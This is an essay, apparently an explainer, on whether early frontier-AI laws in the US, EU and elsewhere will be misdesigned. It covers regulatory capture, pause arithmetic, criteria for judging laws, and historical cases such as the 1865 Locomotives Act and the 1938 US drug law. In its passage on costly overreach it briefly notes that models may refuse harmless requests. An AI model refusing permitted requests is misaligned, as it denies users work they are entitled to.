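# Can Democratic Legislatures Regulate Frontier AI Well? How to Judge the Odds That Early AI Laws Are Badly Designed

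## The argument that the first AI laws will be badly designed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of these models, and legislatures on three continents have passed or drafted laws about these models. Many people who expect governments to regulate frontier AI, including people who want them to, also expect the early laws to be badly designed. They expect laws that address the wrong danger, go out of date within a year or two, or are hard to undo.

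A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and normally only the legislature can change it. A delegated rule is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers granted by a statute, and the agency can revise it without a new vote. American drafts differ on how much to delegate. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, compared two of them in October 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, includes very strong rulemaking powers, while a draft that Anthropic was circulating includes almost none. Bullock thought the weaker version was defensible for someone who distrusts the executive, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse strong rulemaking powers.

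Rules that legislatures delegate to agencies can also become outdated. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes how American rulemaking has accumulated so many procedures and legal risks that agencies increasingly avoid it and issue informal guidance instead, a process administrative lawyers call ossification.

One more term, preemption, means the overriding of state law by federal law. It matters because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the states have gone ahead without one. The main laws and bills at issue are these:

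- The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI products in general and sets separate duties for general-purpose models.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act is a framework law, in force since January 2026.
- California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.
- Colorado's AI Act of 2024 told developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.
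- The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. A limit of this sort is a compute threshold. An earlier House draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

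### Barnett's argument of 2023

In November 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett disputed an assumption he often found in writing about AI risk, that society would either notice the danger too late or do little about it. He called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity and thought that year's events had refuted it. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an AI safety summit, Congress had held a hearing on AI risk, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, all while AI still had tiny effects on the economy. Barnett expected governments to do more as the systems grew more powerful and voters more worried. He concluded that substantial regulation would come by default, so people who cared about AI risk should shift effort from getting laws passed to designing them well.

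He worried that legislators might act hastily and adopt rules based on thin evidence or inaccurate models of the risk. Such rules could reduce some dangers slightly while doing great harm elsewhere. He gave the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as an example of a technology law that Congress had botched.

Some readers objected to "by default" because people worried about AI catastrophe had worked hard for the policies Barnett listed. The year's events might therefore show only what lobbying can do, not what happens without it. Cases where those people had little influence help to test this objection. China had regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI by the end of 2023, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, well before extinction risk became a mainstream subject. These cases support the view that some AI regulation happens without such lobbying.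 They are much weaker evidence that regulation of catastrophic risk does, because the measures mostly addressed other harms.

### Three claims that people run together

The pessimistic argument depends on the claims that legislatures will pass AI laws, that the first ones will be crude, and that crude laws will do lasting harm. People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for all three, although any one can be true while the others are false.

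The claim that AI laws will come looks right for the EU and several American states, but it remains unproven for Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent, though the count includes AI bills of every kind. Even bills with broad support can fail. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on frontier developers cleared a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". In Congress, the FRONTIER Act was still being revised three years after Barnett's essay, and its Republican co-author had not yet signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects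 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the law firm still thinks divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

A legislature cannot usefully order companies to avoid building dangerous models, because nobody could say in advance which models those are. Instead it uses a proxy for the danger, a measurable feature such as computing power or revenue. A rule is crude, or misspecified, when its proxy no longer tracks its purpose, so that obeying it does little good or does harm. People who agree that the first AI laws will be crude often disagree about whether they will be too strict or too weak.

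How much lasting harm a bad provision does depends on how quickly the legislature corrects it. A provision repaired within a year causes some compliance work and some embarrassment. The harm is greater if the statute has no sunset clause (a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it), or if it preempts other legislatures that might have done better. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the failed bill, made this complaint about three-year preemption at a panel in December 2026, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

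### What legislators know

The first reason people give for expecting crude laws is that legislators know too little. Dickinson, a law professor, builds on what the economist Friedrich Hayek called the knowledge problem. To regulate self-driving cars, a legislature has to understand sensors and decision-making algorithms, as well as how people in different places drive, what the roads and weather are like there, and how much risk each person would accept for convenience. Legislators could in principle learn about the sensors, but nobody can collect everyone's preferences, since people often discover their own only when they have to choose. Dickinson adds that researchers have studied moderate drinking for a hundred years or more without establishing whether it helps or harms people. That ought to discourage confidence about generative AI, where a statute would punish anyone who departs from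 the current guess.

The argument may be too broad, because it would count equally against building codes and aviation rules. Dickinson asks whether the gains from a law on deepfake political ads outweigh the loss of the parody it deters. No one knows, but that isn't evidence that the law does net harm. Dickinson would rather leave new technologies to courts, which apply general principles of tort and contract. But courts mostly act after someone has been injured, and the people most worried about frontier AI fear injuries that would leave no one to bring a lawsuit. Legislators can also choose laws that they can write with less knowledge. AEI defends the three state frontier laws on this ground, arguing that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

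*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of four short fictions that was online by July 2023, begins with a story about a law written in ignorance. Alice works on the safety team of an AI company. A federal agency will not approve the company's new model because it is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice thinks this flaw is trivial and is frightened by capabilities that nobody has properly explored. Congress wrote the agency's rules before the technique that now matters was invented, and everyone knows they are out of date. Her manager still tells her to work only on the approval or lose her job. The law makes one part of safety work compulsory, and that part crowds out the rest. The essay's real-world comparison is with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. The crowding-out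 depends on the company keeping its safety staff roughly fixed, and a firm that hired compliance officers alongside its researchers would mostly avoid it.

If certification is expensive, companies may also present a new and more dangerous model as a small improvement on an old one. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts this and cites Boeing's 737 MAX 8 as a precedent.

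Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony that American legislators heard while they were learning about AI, from six hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. By one of Leach's counts, industry representatives made up ten of the sixteen participants, though Leach also says that 21 people testified. Senators repeated industry claims without the qualifications. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

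Other examples in the study are weaker. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie is out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker did not get it from that testimony. Quotations that illustrate a theme also cannot show how common it was or whether it changed anyone's vote. And even if industry did shape the senators' views, Leach fears that they will regulate too little, which is nearly the opposite of Dickinson's fear.

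### Haste after a scare

Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The reasoning in the last stage is that of an old joke about politicians: "We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this."

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes an extreme version of the cycle. A hit film that ends with an AI killing everyone on Earth frightens the United States into shutting down its AI laboratories and banning the connection of more than a handful of advanced chips. Research moves to India, China, Australia and other countries that the United States cannot pressure. One to four years later, the world faces the same danger, but the work is spread across more places, some of them less interested in safety. Meanwhile, American safety researchers have learned little because the models they used were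 too weak. The essay does not present this exact world as likely. It claims that a ban in one country moves the activity elsewhere when other countries can carry on, which is plausible. The story's weak point is that it assumes, without argument, that those countries could catch up quickly.

Barnett also gave reasons to expect better laws. He thought AI capabilities would rise noticeably over years, giving governments time to observe and study failures. He argued that people think ahead, often rely on well-informed experts, and naturally care about not being killed by AI. He expected governments to adopt roughly the rules that mainstream safety researchers would write, and he gave a numerical forecast for one case, tests for deception in the most powerful models. This is in slight tension with his warning about hasty rules, but the two are consistent if he meant that legislators would respond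 sensibly to the most visible dangers and get the details wrong.

If haste makes bad law, waiting won't necessarily help, because a legislature with nothing prepared may end up writing its law in the weeks after an accident. Anthropic gave this reason for acting earlier when it warned about knee-jerk rules in 2024.

### Coalitions and short horizons

A law needs a majority, and the members of a majority may want different things. In another of the four stories, Barbara and Brian ask for computing time to run a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The agency refuses them, though it approves huge training runs for large laboratories and defence contractors. Brian is baffled, because Congress created the agency to fight extinction risk. Barbara explains that nobody should expect the agency to pursue a goal, because the coalition that created it had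 incompatible goals. She says it follows procedures instead, and these suit organisations that already know how to deal with the government. The essay compares this with American environmental review, where exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable ones.

The American coalition for AI legislation looks like this. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded the same night that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill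 to do it. Other lawmakers care mainly about data centers, jobs or civil rights, as Crowell & Moring's survey of the new Congress shows. A majority made up of all these groups might pass a law with a clause for each, or it might pass nothing. Disclosure duties could be the one thing most of them can accept, which may partly explain why three states settled on transparency, though this is a guess.

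Another worry is that elected officials have short time horizons. In the discussion that followed Tabarrok (2024), *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a reader asked why anyone would trust firms that care only about the next quarter's profit to handle existential risk. Tabarrok answered that firms are better than governments at weighing future costs because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer has a reason to preserve the soil in the last season, since exhausting it would lower the farm's sale value, while a representative near the end of a term limit has no similar incentive to protect long-term value. The reader replied that this argument proves too much, because representatives who followed only their own interest would obey the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless.

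The farm is a favourable case because a buyer can test the soil and the damage stays on the land. Much of the harm from a frontier AI system would fall on people who never owned shares in the company, and its sale price would not reflect that harm. Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways" and leaves open whether governments can improve them. Members of Congress have no term limits, and the pressure on them comes from the next election, which should make them neglect slow or distant dangers. The argument therefore predicts too little legislation before a scare more readily than it predicts badly drafted legislation.

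### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to govern. The economist George Stigler formalised the theory in 1971. A rule's gains and losses fall heavily on a few firms, while its remaining effects are spread thinly over millions of people. Each firm therefore has good reason to spend money on shaping the rule, while each citizen has almost none. In a technical field, the regulator also depends on the firms for information. Over time the rules drift towards what the firms prefer, even if no one takes a bribe. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to call for regulation and help write it, and so keep out smaller rivals.

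In the last of the four stories, this leads Congress to forbid anyone without a licence to train a model above a certain amount of computation. The law outlaws the useful open-source models, so everyone has to buy AI from the big companies, whose profits double. Eventually three corporations make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies more groups that might try to shape AI regulation for their own benefit. If AI can automate much professional work, schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies all have incomes to protect, and a central AI regulator would be an obvious place to seek protection. This part of the theory deserves more attention than it gets. It predicts rules that restrict useful applications of AI without reducing catastrophic risk.

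Capture theory supports two opposite predictions about AI companies: heavy rules that only the largest companies can afford, or light rules that let them carry on as before. The evidence so far counts more against the first. The FRONTIER Act exempts everyone below 10^26 operations. Utah's bill used the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Critics of New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed, worried about harm to small startups, among other things. A LawAI commentary from around June 2025 judged both to be "actually pretty good laws" by the critics' own criteria.

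Light rules are a more serious possibility, and Anthropic's draft bill is the best current example. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and read it as business interests winning out over safety. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law, that preemption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard, and that the company would revise its wording to clarify the states' role.

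A regulated firm handed legislators a ready-made text, the press published it, and within days critics had won a promise to change part of it. Motives are hard to infer from a draft, but the kind of capture Stigler described works best when few people are watching, and many people are watching AI law. Industry has also lost some major fights. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the CCIA had asked for a veto. Public attention may fade once agencies start writing the detailed rules, which would make capture easier.

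### Whether a bad law is worse than none

Suppose the pessimists are right and the first laws misfire. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the comments on Tabarrok's essay that this does not settle the matter. Supporters of regulation know that it "often sucks or misfires", he wrote, and they think the world has to try, because a world that leaves AGI unregulated is in more danger still. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

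Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted arguments of that form. He borrowed an argument from the researcher Scott Garrabrant that someone who believes everything is doomed should try not to break anything, because humanity's best hope is that this belief is wrong, in which case drastic action does damage. Ngo thought the regulation that would satisfy people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80 percent had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself. It might lead to totalitarianism or hand AI to governments that are worse than companies at alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He also said that supporters of regulation had written very little about how capture could increase the danger.

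Kokotajlo replied that he had raised regulatory capture with Ngo many times and had called it the most likely outcome. He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it, and argued that a high failure rate is no reason to refuse. He did not want more regulation in general. At minimum, he wanted companies to be required to report to the public what their internal systems can do, with a written case for why those systems are safe that outsiders could challenge. He thought rules built on evaluations and mitigations ran a high risk of capture. He thought a simple pause would be harder to corrupt, though he did not expect one.

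The two differ over how large the risk is. The surgery comparison is persuasive if the patient has an 80 percent chance of dying without the operation, but a risky operation is much harder to defend if that chance is 10 percent, because the patient will probably recover without it.

Barnett, who joined the same discussion, noted that about 0.7 percent of people die each year. He argued that a one-year pause is therefore worth it for people alive now only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to below 9.3 percent. This threshold favors opponents of a pause, since it assumes that AI would otherwise have saved everyone who died that year. Kokotajlo accepted the figure for people who focus mostly on those now living, and guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points.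 Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent, so he could hardly accept an improvement that large. Neither had data on the effect of a pause.

### Which premises facts can settle

No record will settle how likely a catastrophe is, or whether governments or companies would be better at alignment. It is only a little easier to establish what would have happened without a given law, because researchers have to infer it from comparisons with other places and times.

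Much of the rest can be checked against public evidence. Anyone can compare a statute's thresholds with the models that companies have released since and see which ones it misses. Dates show how long after a scare a legislature voted. Comparing successive drafts of a bill with what lobbyists asked for shows who got what, though rarely why. Later amendments are also public and may be the most useful evidence. Most of the crudeness that Barnett feared is temporary if legislatures usually repair bad provisions within a year or two, but even a modest error rate is a serious problem if they usually leave those provisions alone.

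## What counts as a good law and what counts as a harmful one

Nobody can say how often legislatures write bad AI laws without a standard for telling bad laws from good ones, and the standard has to work for a licensing scheme as well as for a disclosure rule. Five questions cover most of what matters:

- Does the law reach the systems that carry the risk?
- If every company obeyed it, would the risk fall?
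- Are its costs proportionate to the risk it removes?
- Can the government enforce it?
- Can the legislature correct it?

We can judge whether a law reaches far enough only after naming the risk it is meant to address. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the media call both Colorado's AI Act and California's frontier law, SB 53, landmark AI legislation. Colorado's law was about biased automated decisions and California's is about catastrophes, so it would make no sense to fault Colorado's for not addressing AI-assisted cyberattacks. The test is whether the law covers each of the systems most likely to cause the named harm. For frontier laws, coverage often depends on a compute threshold.

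One way to test a law's duties is to ask what companies would do differently if they complied perfectly. If they would only file a report, the risk falls only if someone reads the report and acts on it. It also matters who has the duty. Tort lawyers often assign liability to the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply, but people disagree about who that is. When a chatbot gives false medical advice, for example, the developer could have trained it to be more careful, the company offering it could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the advice. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests holding developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures and users responsible for deliberate misuse.

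A law's harms include the useful products it prevents, as well as the money companies spend on compliance staff. Enforcement depends on whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to act, and whether the penalties deter violations. Officials can check whether a company submitted a model for review more easily than they can check whether its internal practices match its public promises. The likelihood of punishment deters far more than its severity, so funding detection may prevent more violations than raising the maximum fine.

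*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that AI policies should be provisional, with revision and rollback built in, because early interventions can lock in paths that are hard for later rules to change. The way to test whether a provision can be corrected is to ask who could change it if it turned out to be wrong, and how long that would take.

A good answer to one of these questions can't always make up for a bad answer to another. A law that covers the wrong systems, doesn't change what companies do, or isn't enforced has almost no benefit, even if it costs little. Cost and ease of correction are matters of degree, and an expensive rule is easier to accept if the legislature can drop it quickly.

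### What would have happened without the law

The useful comparison is between a law and what would have happened without it. Every real law falls short on some of these questions, so all of them would look bad compared with an ideal one.

American agencies are supposed to make this comparison for their own rules. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, recommends a "no-action" baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a draft revision added that if a harm is expected to get worse, the baseline should reflect that. The budget office adopted a revised version and then rescinded it in January 2025 (Cordes 2026), but the advice is still sound for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Agencies have often done this badly. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, scored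 the baselines in 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 at an average of 2.4 out of 5. In 15 cases the agency had asserted a baseline without evidence.

The same law can count as good or harmful depending on the baseline. Suppose a hypothetical bill requires frontier developers to pay for independent tests before releasing a model. It prevents $1 billion of expected damage a year and costs $600 million a year, for a net benefit of $400 million. Suppose also that a more careful legislature, starting two years later, would write a law that prevents $1.8 billion a year at the same cost. Or the president might order the same tests without any statute. The table compares these options over five years, and all its numbers are illustrative.

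| What happens without the bill | Net benefit without the bill | Net benefit with the bill | Difference the bill makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $0 | $2.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| A better law after two years, which the bill would block | $3.6 billion | $2.0 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| A better law after two years, which would replace the bill | $3.6 billion | $4.4 billion | +$0.8 billion |
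| An executive order that lasts five years | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $0 |
| An executive order revoked after two years | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion | +$1.2 billion |

The same bill does harm only when it blocks the better law, for example because legislators feel they have dealt with the subject. Revocation is a realistic possibility, since President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Comparing the bill with no law also requires care, because if companies would have tested their models anyway, part of the $1 billion belongs in the baseline and the bill achieves less than its sponsors claim.

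### Broad early controls and narrow later ones

A legislature that acts before any harm has happened must guess what the harm will be, so its law tends to be too broad. If it waits, it can learn from real cases and write a more precise law, but people are hurt in the meantime. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is worth more when a harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for any remedy, as with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They expect an effective system to need both prevention and remedies after the fact. Developers pay for prevention at first and usually pass the cost on to customers, while a system that relies on lawsuits leaves victims to cover their own losses until they win.

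Lawmakers face a similar trade-off when they choose which part of the supply chain to regulate. A government can enforce rules on advanced chips because few companies make them, but *Mapping AI Policy* notes that export controls on chips constrain medical research as much as weapons development. A rule about one application does not restrict other uses, but someone has to monitor how people use the product, which is hard at scale.

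Early laws can still be narrow in whom they cover. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a possible "governance window" while a few large developers' models are far ahead of those everyone else can use. During that time, a law can target just those developers. If the gap closes, as the paper's model predicts, a later law would have to cover far more people to have the same effect. This forecast could be wrong, but it weakens the usual case for waiting, at least for dangers that only the strongest models pose. For harms that depend on how people use a model, waiting for evidence still looks sensible.

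### Four bad outcomes

The mildest way a law can fail is by producing useless paperwork. Companies file documents and then make the decisions they would have made anyway. The signs would be that regulators never ask follow-up questions and developers cannot name a release that the process changed.

Costly overreach is different because the law may well reduce some harm, but its side effects outweigh that benefit. Companies withdraw useful products or keep them out of the jurisdiction, and models refuse harmless requests. Sometimes a court identifies the problem first, as when federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that the courts did so because the laws were broad enough to chill parody and satire.

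Compliance paperwork becomes dangerous when people trust it. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that a rule no one can meaningfully enforce may be worse than no rule, because it creates an "illusion of oversight" while harmful practices continue. One sign of this would be customers and insurers dropping their own checks because a company complies with the law. Another would be legislators rejecting a stronger bill by arguing that the subject is already covered. The clearest sign would be a serious accident at a company whose filings met every requirement.

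The worst outcome is a law that raises the risk it was meant to lower. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this could happen. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and puts some effort into its safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use, adds more safety, and shares the revenue with the developer. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

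An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose each point of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and adding *x* points costs a company *x*². Without a law, each company adds 1 point. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company earns 4, spends 1 and keeps 3. Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8. The developer can add nothing, because the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless and will still make a profit of 0.36. The developer then earns 3.6 and spends nothing, so it keeps more than the 3 it kept without the law. The product ends up at 1.8, which is less safe than the 2 it reached without the law.

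A minimum of 1.4 would have changed nothing, because the developer would get only 2.8 by free-riding. Requiring the developer to add at least 1 point as well would bring the product back to 2. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can make products safer and better than they would be without regulation. This result is theoretical and assumes that the developer earns its money through specialists. Frontier companies also sell directly to the public, and the state frontier laws put duties on developers. The model is therefore mainly a reason to be wary of laws that regulate only applications.

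Signs of a harmful law could include developers cutting their safety budgets after it passes, products clustering just above the legal minimum, and dangerous work moving to places the law does not reach. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists several ways a pause in AI development could backfire. A national-security exemption could push the work into the military, where there is less transparency. Hardware and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends.

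Some of the evidence is ambiguous. A year without fines could mean that every company complied or that nobody checked.

### The arithmetic of a one-year pause

In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Barnett set a bar of 0.7 percentage points for a one-year pause. That figure shows how much a verdict can depend on a few assumptions.

Suppose that advanced AI either kills everyone, with probability *p*, or ends ordinary death for everyone still alive. A person's chance of survival without a pause is 1 − *p*. With a one-year pause, the person first has to live through the year. Let *m* be the chance of dying in that year from ordinary causes, and let *d* be the amount by which the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe. The pause improves the person's chances if

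(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*, which means *d* > *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*).

With *p* at 10 percent and *m* at 0.7 percent, the bar is 0.63 percentage points. It is slightly below 0.7 because some of the people who die during the pause would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Mortality is a little higher than Barnett's figure, though. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) reproduces UN figures of 0.75 percent for 2019 and a projected 0.77 percent, or 63.6 million deaths, for 2026. Using the 2026 figure raises the bar to 0.70 points.

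If *p* is 80 percent, the bar drops to 0.15 points. A pause therefore doesn't have to achieve as much to be worthwhile to someone who expects disaster, and such a person usually also thinks it would achieve more. Another commenter pointed out that *p* should be the chance of catastrophe given that someone builds powerful AI. If powerful AI might never be built, that chance is higher than the overall chance of catastrophe.

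Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Bostrom gives a reason to expect something similar. He argues that researchers learn fastest in the first weeks and months after they can study the real system, and then the easy gains run out. Barnett found it plausible that a pause could achieve the required reduction but was sceptical of the explanations people had given for how it would help. The formula gives the size of that reduction but cannot show whether any pause would achieve it.

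If AI would save only a tenth of the people who die in that year, the bar falls to about 0.07 points. The calculation also leaves out future generations and any improvement in the quality of life. It assumes that the pause works as planned and ends on time, but some of the backfires Bostrom lists would add to the risk.

### Why people who agree on the facts can disagree on the verdict

Two people can accept the same death rate and the same estimate of risk and still want different laws, because they give different weight to people who might live later. Barnett gave substantial weight to existing people, including his family and friends, and thought that "morality is allowed to be partial". Someone who cares just as much about everyone who might live later would consider extinction a far greater loss than the deaths of one generation. Bostrom notes that on this view, even very long delays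 to AI development could be worthwhile if they reduce the risk.

Bostrom's own paper considers only existing people, so its simplest calculation can favor taking very large risks. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, building it immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. In Bostrom's version of the surgery comparison, the risky operation is building superintelligence and the disease is ageing.

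In his fuller models, which allow for safety improving during the wait, the best delay is usually months or a few years. Valuing distant years less and being averse to gambling with one's life both lengthen the best delay in the basic version. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) notes that the crude death rate is not adjusted for age, so it suits a calculation about everyone alive but not about any one person. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a year, so with *p* at 10 percent, the pause would have to lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile for that person. For someone with a 10 percent chance of dying that year, it would have to lower the risk by 10 points, which means removing it entirely.

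Critics object to framing the question this way. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom responded sharply to the philosopher's case for speed, calling AI accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter feared that people would quote a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Someone conceded in reply that the interests of existing people are only one part of a plausible moral view. That seems right, so no mortality figure can settle whether a pause is justified.

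Most AI laws are much less drastic than a pause, and the shorter the delay a law causes, the less it has to reduce the risk to justify that delay. The longest wait that Dario Amodei proposed was 90 days. If it delayed advanced AI by 90 days once, it would need to cut the risk by about 0.17 points, again with *p* at 10 percent. It would need to cut the risk by more if the delay recurred with each new model. A disclosure law that delays nothing has no delay to justify, so people who disagree about a pause can still agree on disclosure, provided that it reduces the risk at all and its other drawbacks are small.

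## How earlier laws on new technologies turned out

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that turned out a given way. It gives a starting point for judging a law that has no record yet. To calculate one for early technology laws, researchers have to set a rule for choosing the laws, define a bad outcome, and count how many of the chosen laws meet that definition. They have to set the rule first, because anyone who already knows how the laws turned out can pick a rule that gives the answer they want.

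### Choosing the cases

A workable rule is to include any national or EU-wide law that was the first major statute on a new technology, or that a legislature passed within about two years of the disaster or scandal that prompted it. The law should also have been in force for at least eight years, which is long enough to judge its effects.

Lists of famous failures are a poor guide to how often laws fail, because people tend to remember the laws that went wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 laws did harm. If writers mention half of the harmful laws but only one in twenty of the others, a reader will see ten harmful laws and four of the others, and conclude that about 70 percent of laws fail. Successful safety laws are especially easy to forget because people rarely write about crashes that were prevented.

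Dickinson's list of this kind traces the fear of new technology from the printing press to ChatGPT, including novels, magazines, comic books and elevators. Several of his examples involve no statute. He quotes a Brooklyn newspaper that warned in 1899 of a "brain-rot contagion" from magazines, but names no law that resulted. American comic-book publishers censored themselves in 1954 to avoid regulation. The Catholic Church's index of forbidden books and the English Crown's licensing of printers were real controls, but they mainly protected the people in power, which makes them poor guides to a safety law. The list is decent evidence that people overreact to new media, but we can't infer much from it about how safety statutes turn out.

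### Roads, medicines and aircraft

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 may be the most quoted failure. It required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, to warn riders and help horses past. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) explains this as regulators treating a new problem like an old one. Horses bolted and hurt people, but their owners had established rights to use the road, so Parliament gave the machines the speed limit it would have liked to impose on horses. AEI blames the law both for slow travel and for injuries after its repeal in 1896, because people had never learned to avoid fast vehicles.

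AEI gives no figures for either harm. Parliament dropped the compulsory flag in 1878, though someone still had to walk in front, so the law was less rigid than the usual story suggests. Most of the vehicles in 1865 were heavy steam engines that damaged roads. The law probably began to do serious harm only when practical cars appeared in the late 1880s, and that harm is hard to measure. Vermont passed its own red-flag law in 1894 and repealed it two years later.

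The 1865 Act doesn't meet the selection rule, because no disaster prompted it and Parliament had already passed a statute on road locomotives in 1861. The earlier statute allowed ten miles an hour in the country, which the 1865 Act cut to four.

The American drug law of 1938 followed a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold the syrup without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No federal law required a safety test. The government could seize the syrup only because the label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Congress had been arguing over a new drug bill since 1933, and it passed one within a year of the deaths. The law required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling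 it.

The law's best-known success came more than twenty years later, after a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 law to keep asking for better safety data until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, 17 of them in the United States by the FDA's count.

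A single drug can't show that safety review saves more people than it harms. Dickinson points out that FDA staff are blamed when they approve a harmful drug but hardly ever when patients die waiting for a good one, so they have reason to be too cautious. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress added a requirement in 1962 that drugs be shown to be effective, though critics replied that the decline had started earlier. Peltzman's finding counts against the 1962 amendments more than against the original safety test.

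The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 also followed fatal accidents. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people on board, and in the spring of 1958 two more airliners each collided with a military jet. Congress then put civil and military air traffic under one agency with the power to write safety rules. Flying became far safer over the following decades, and American airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash.

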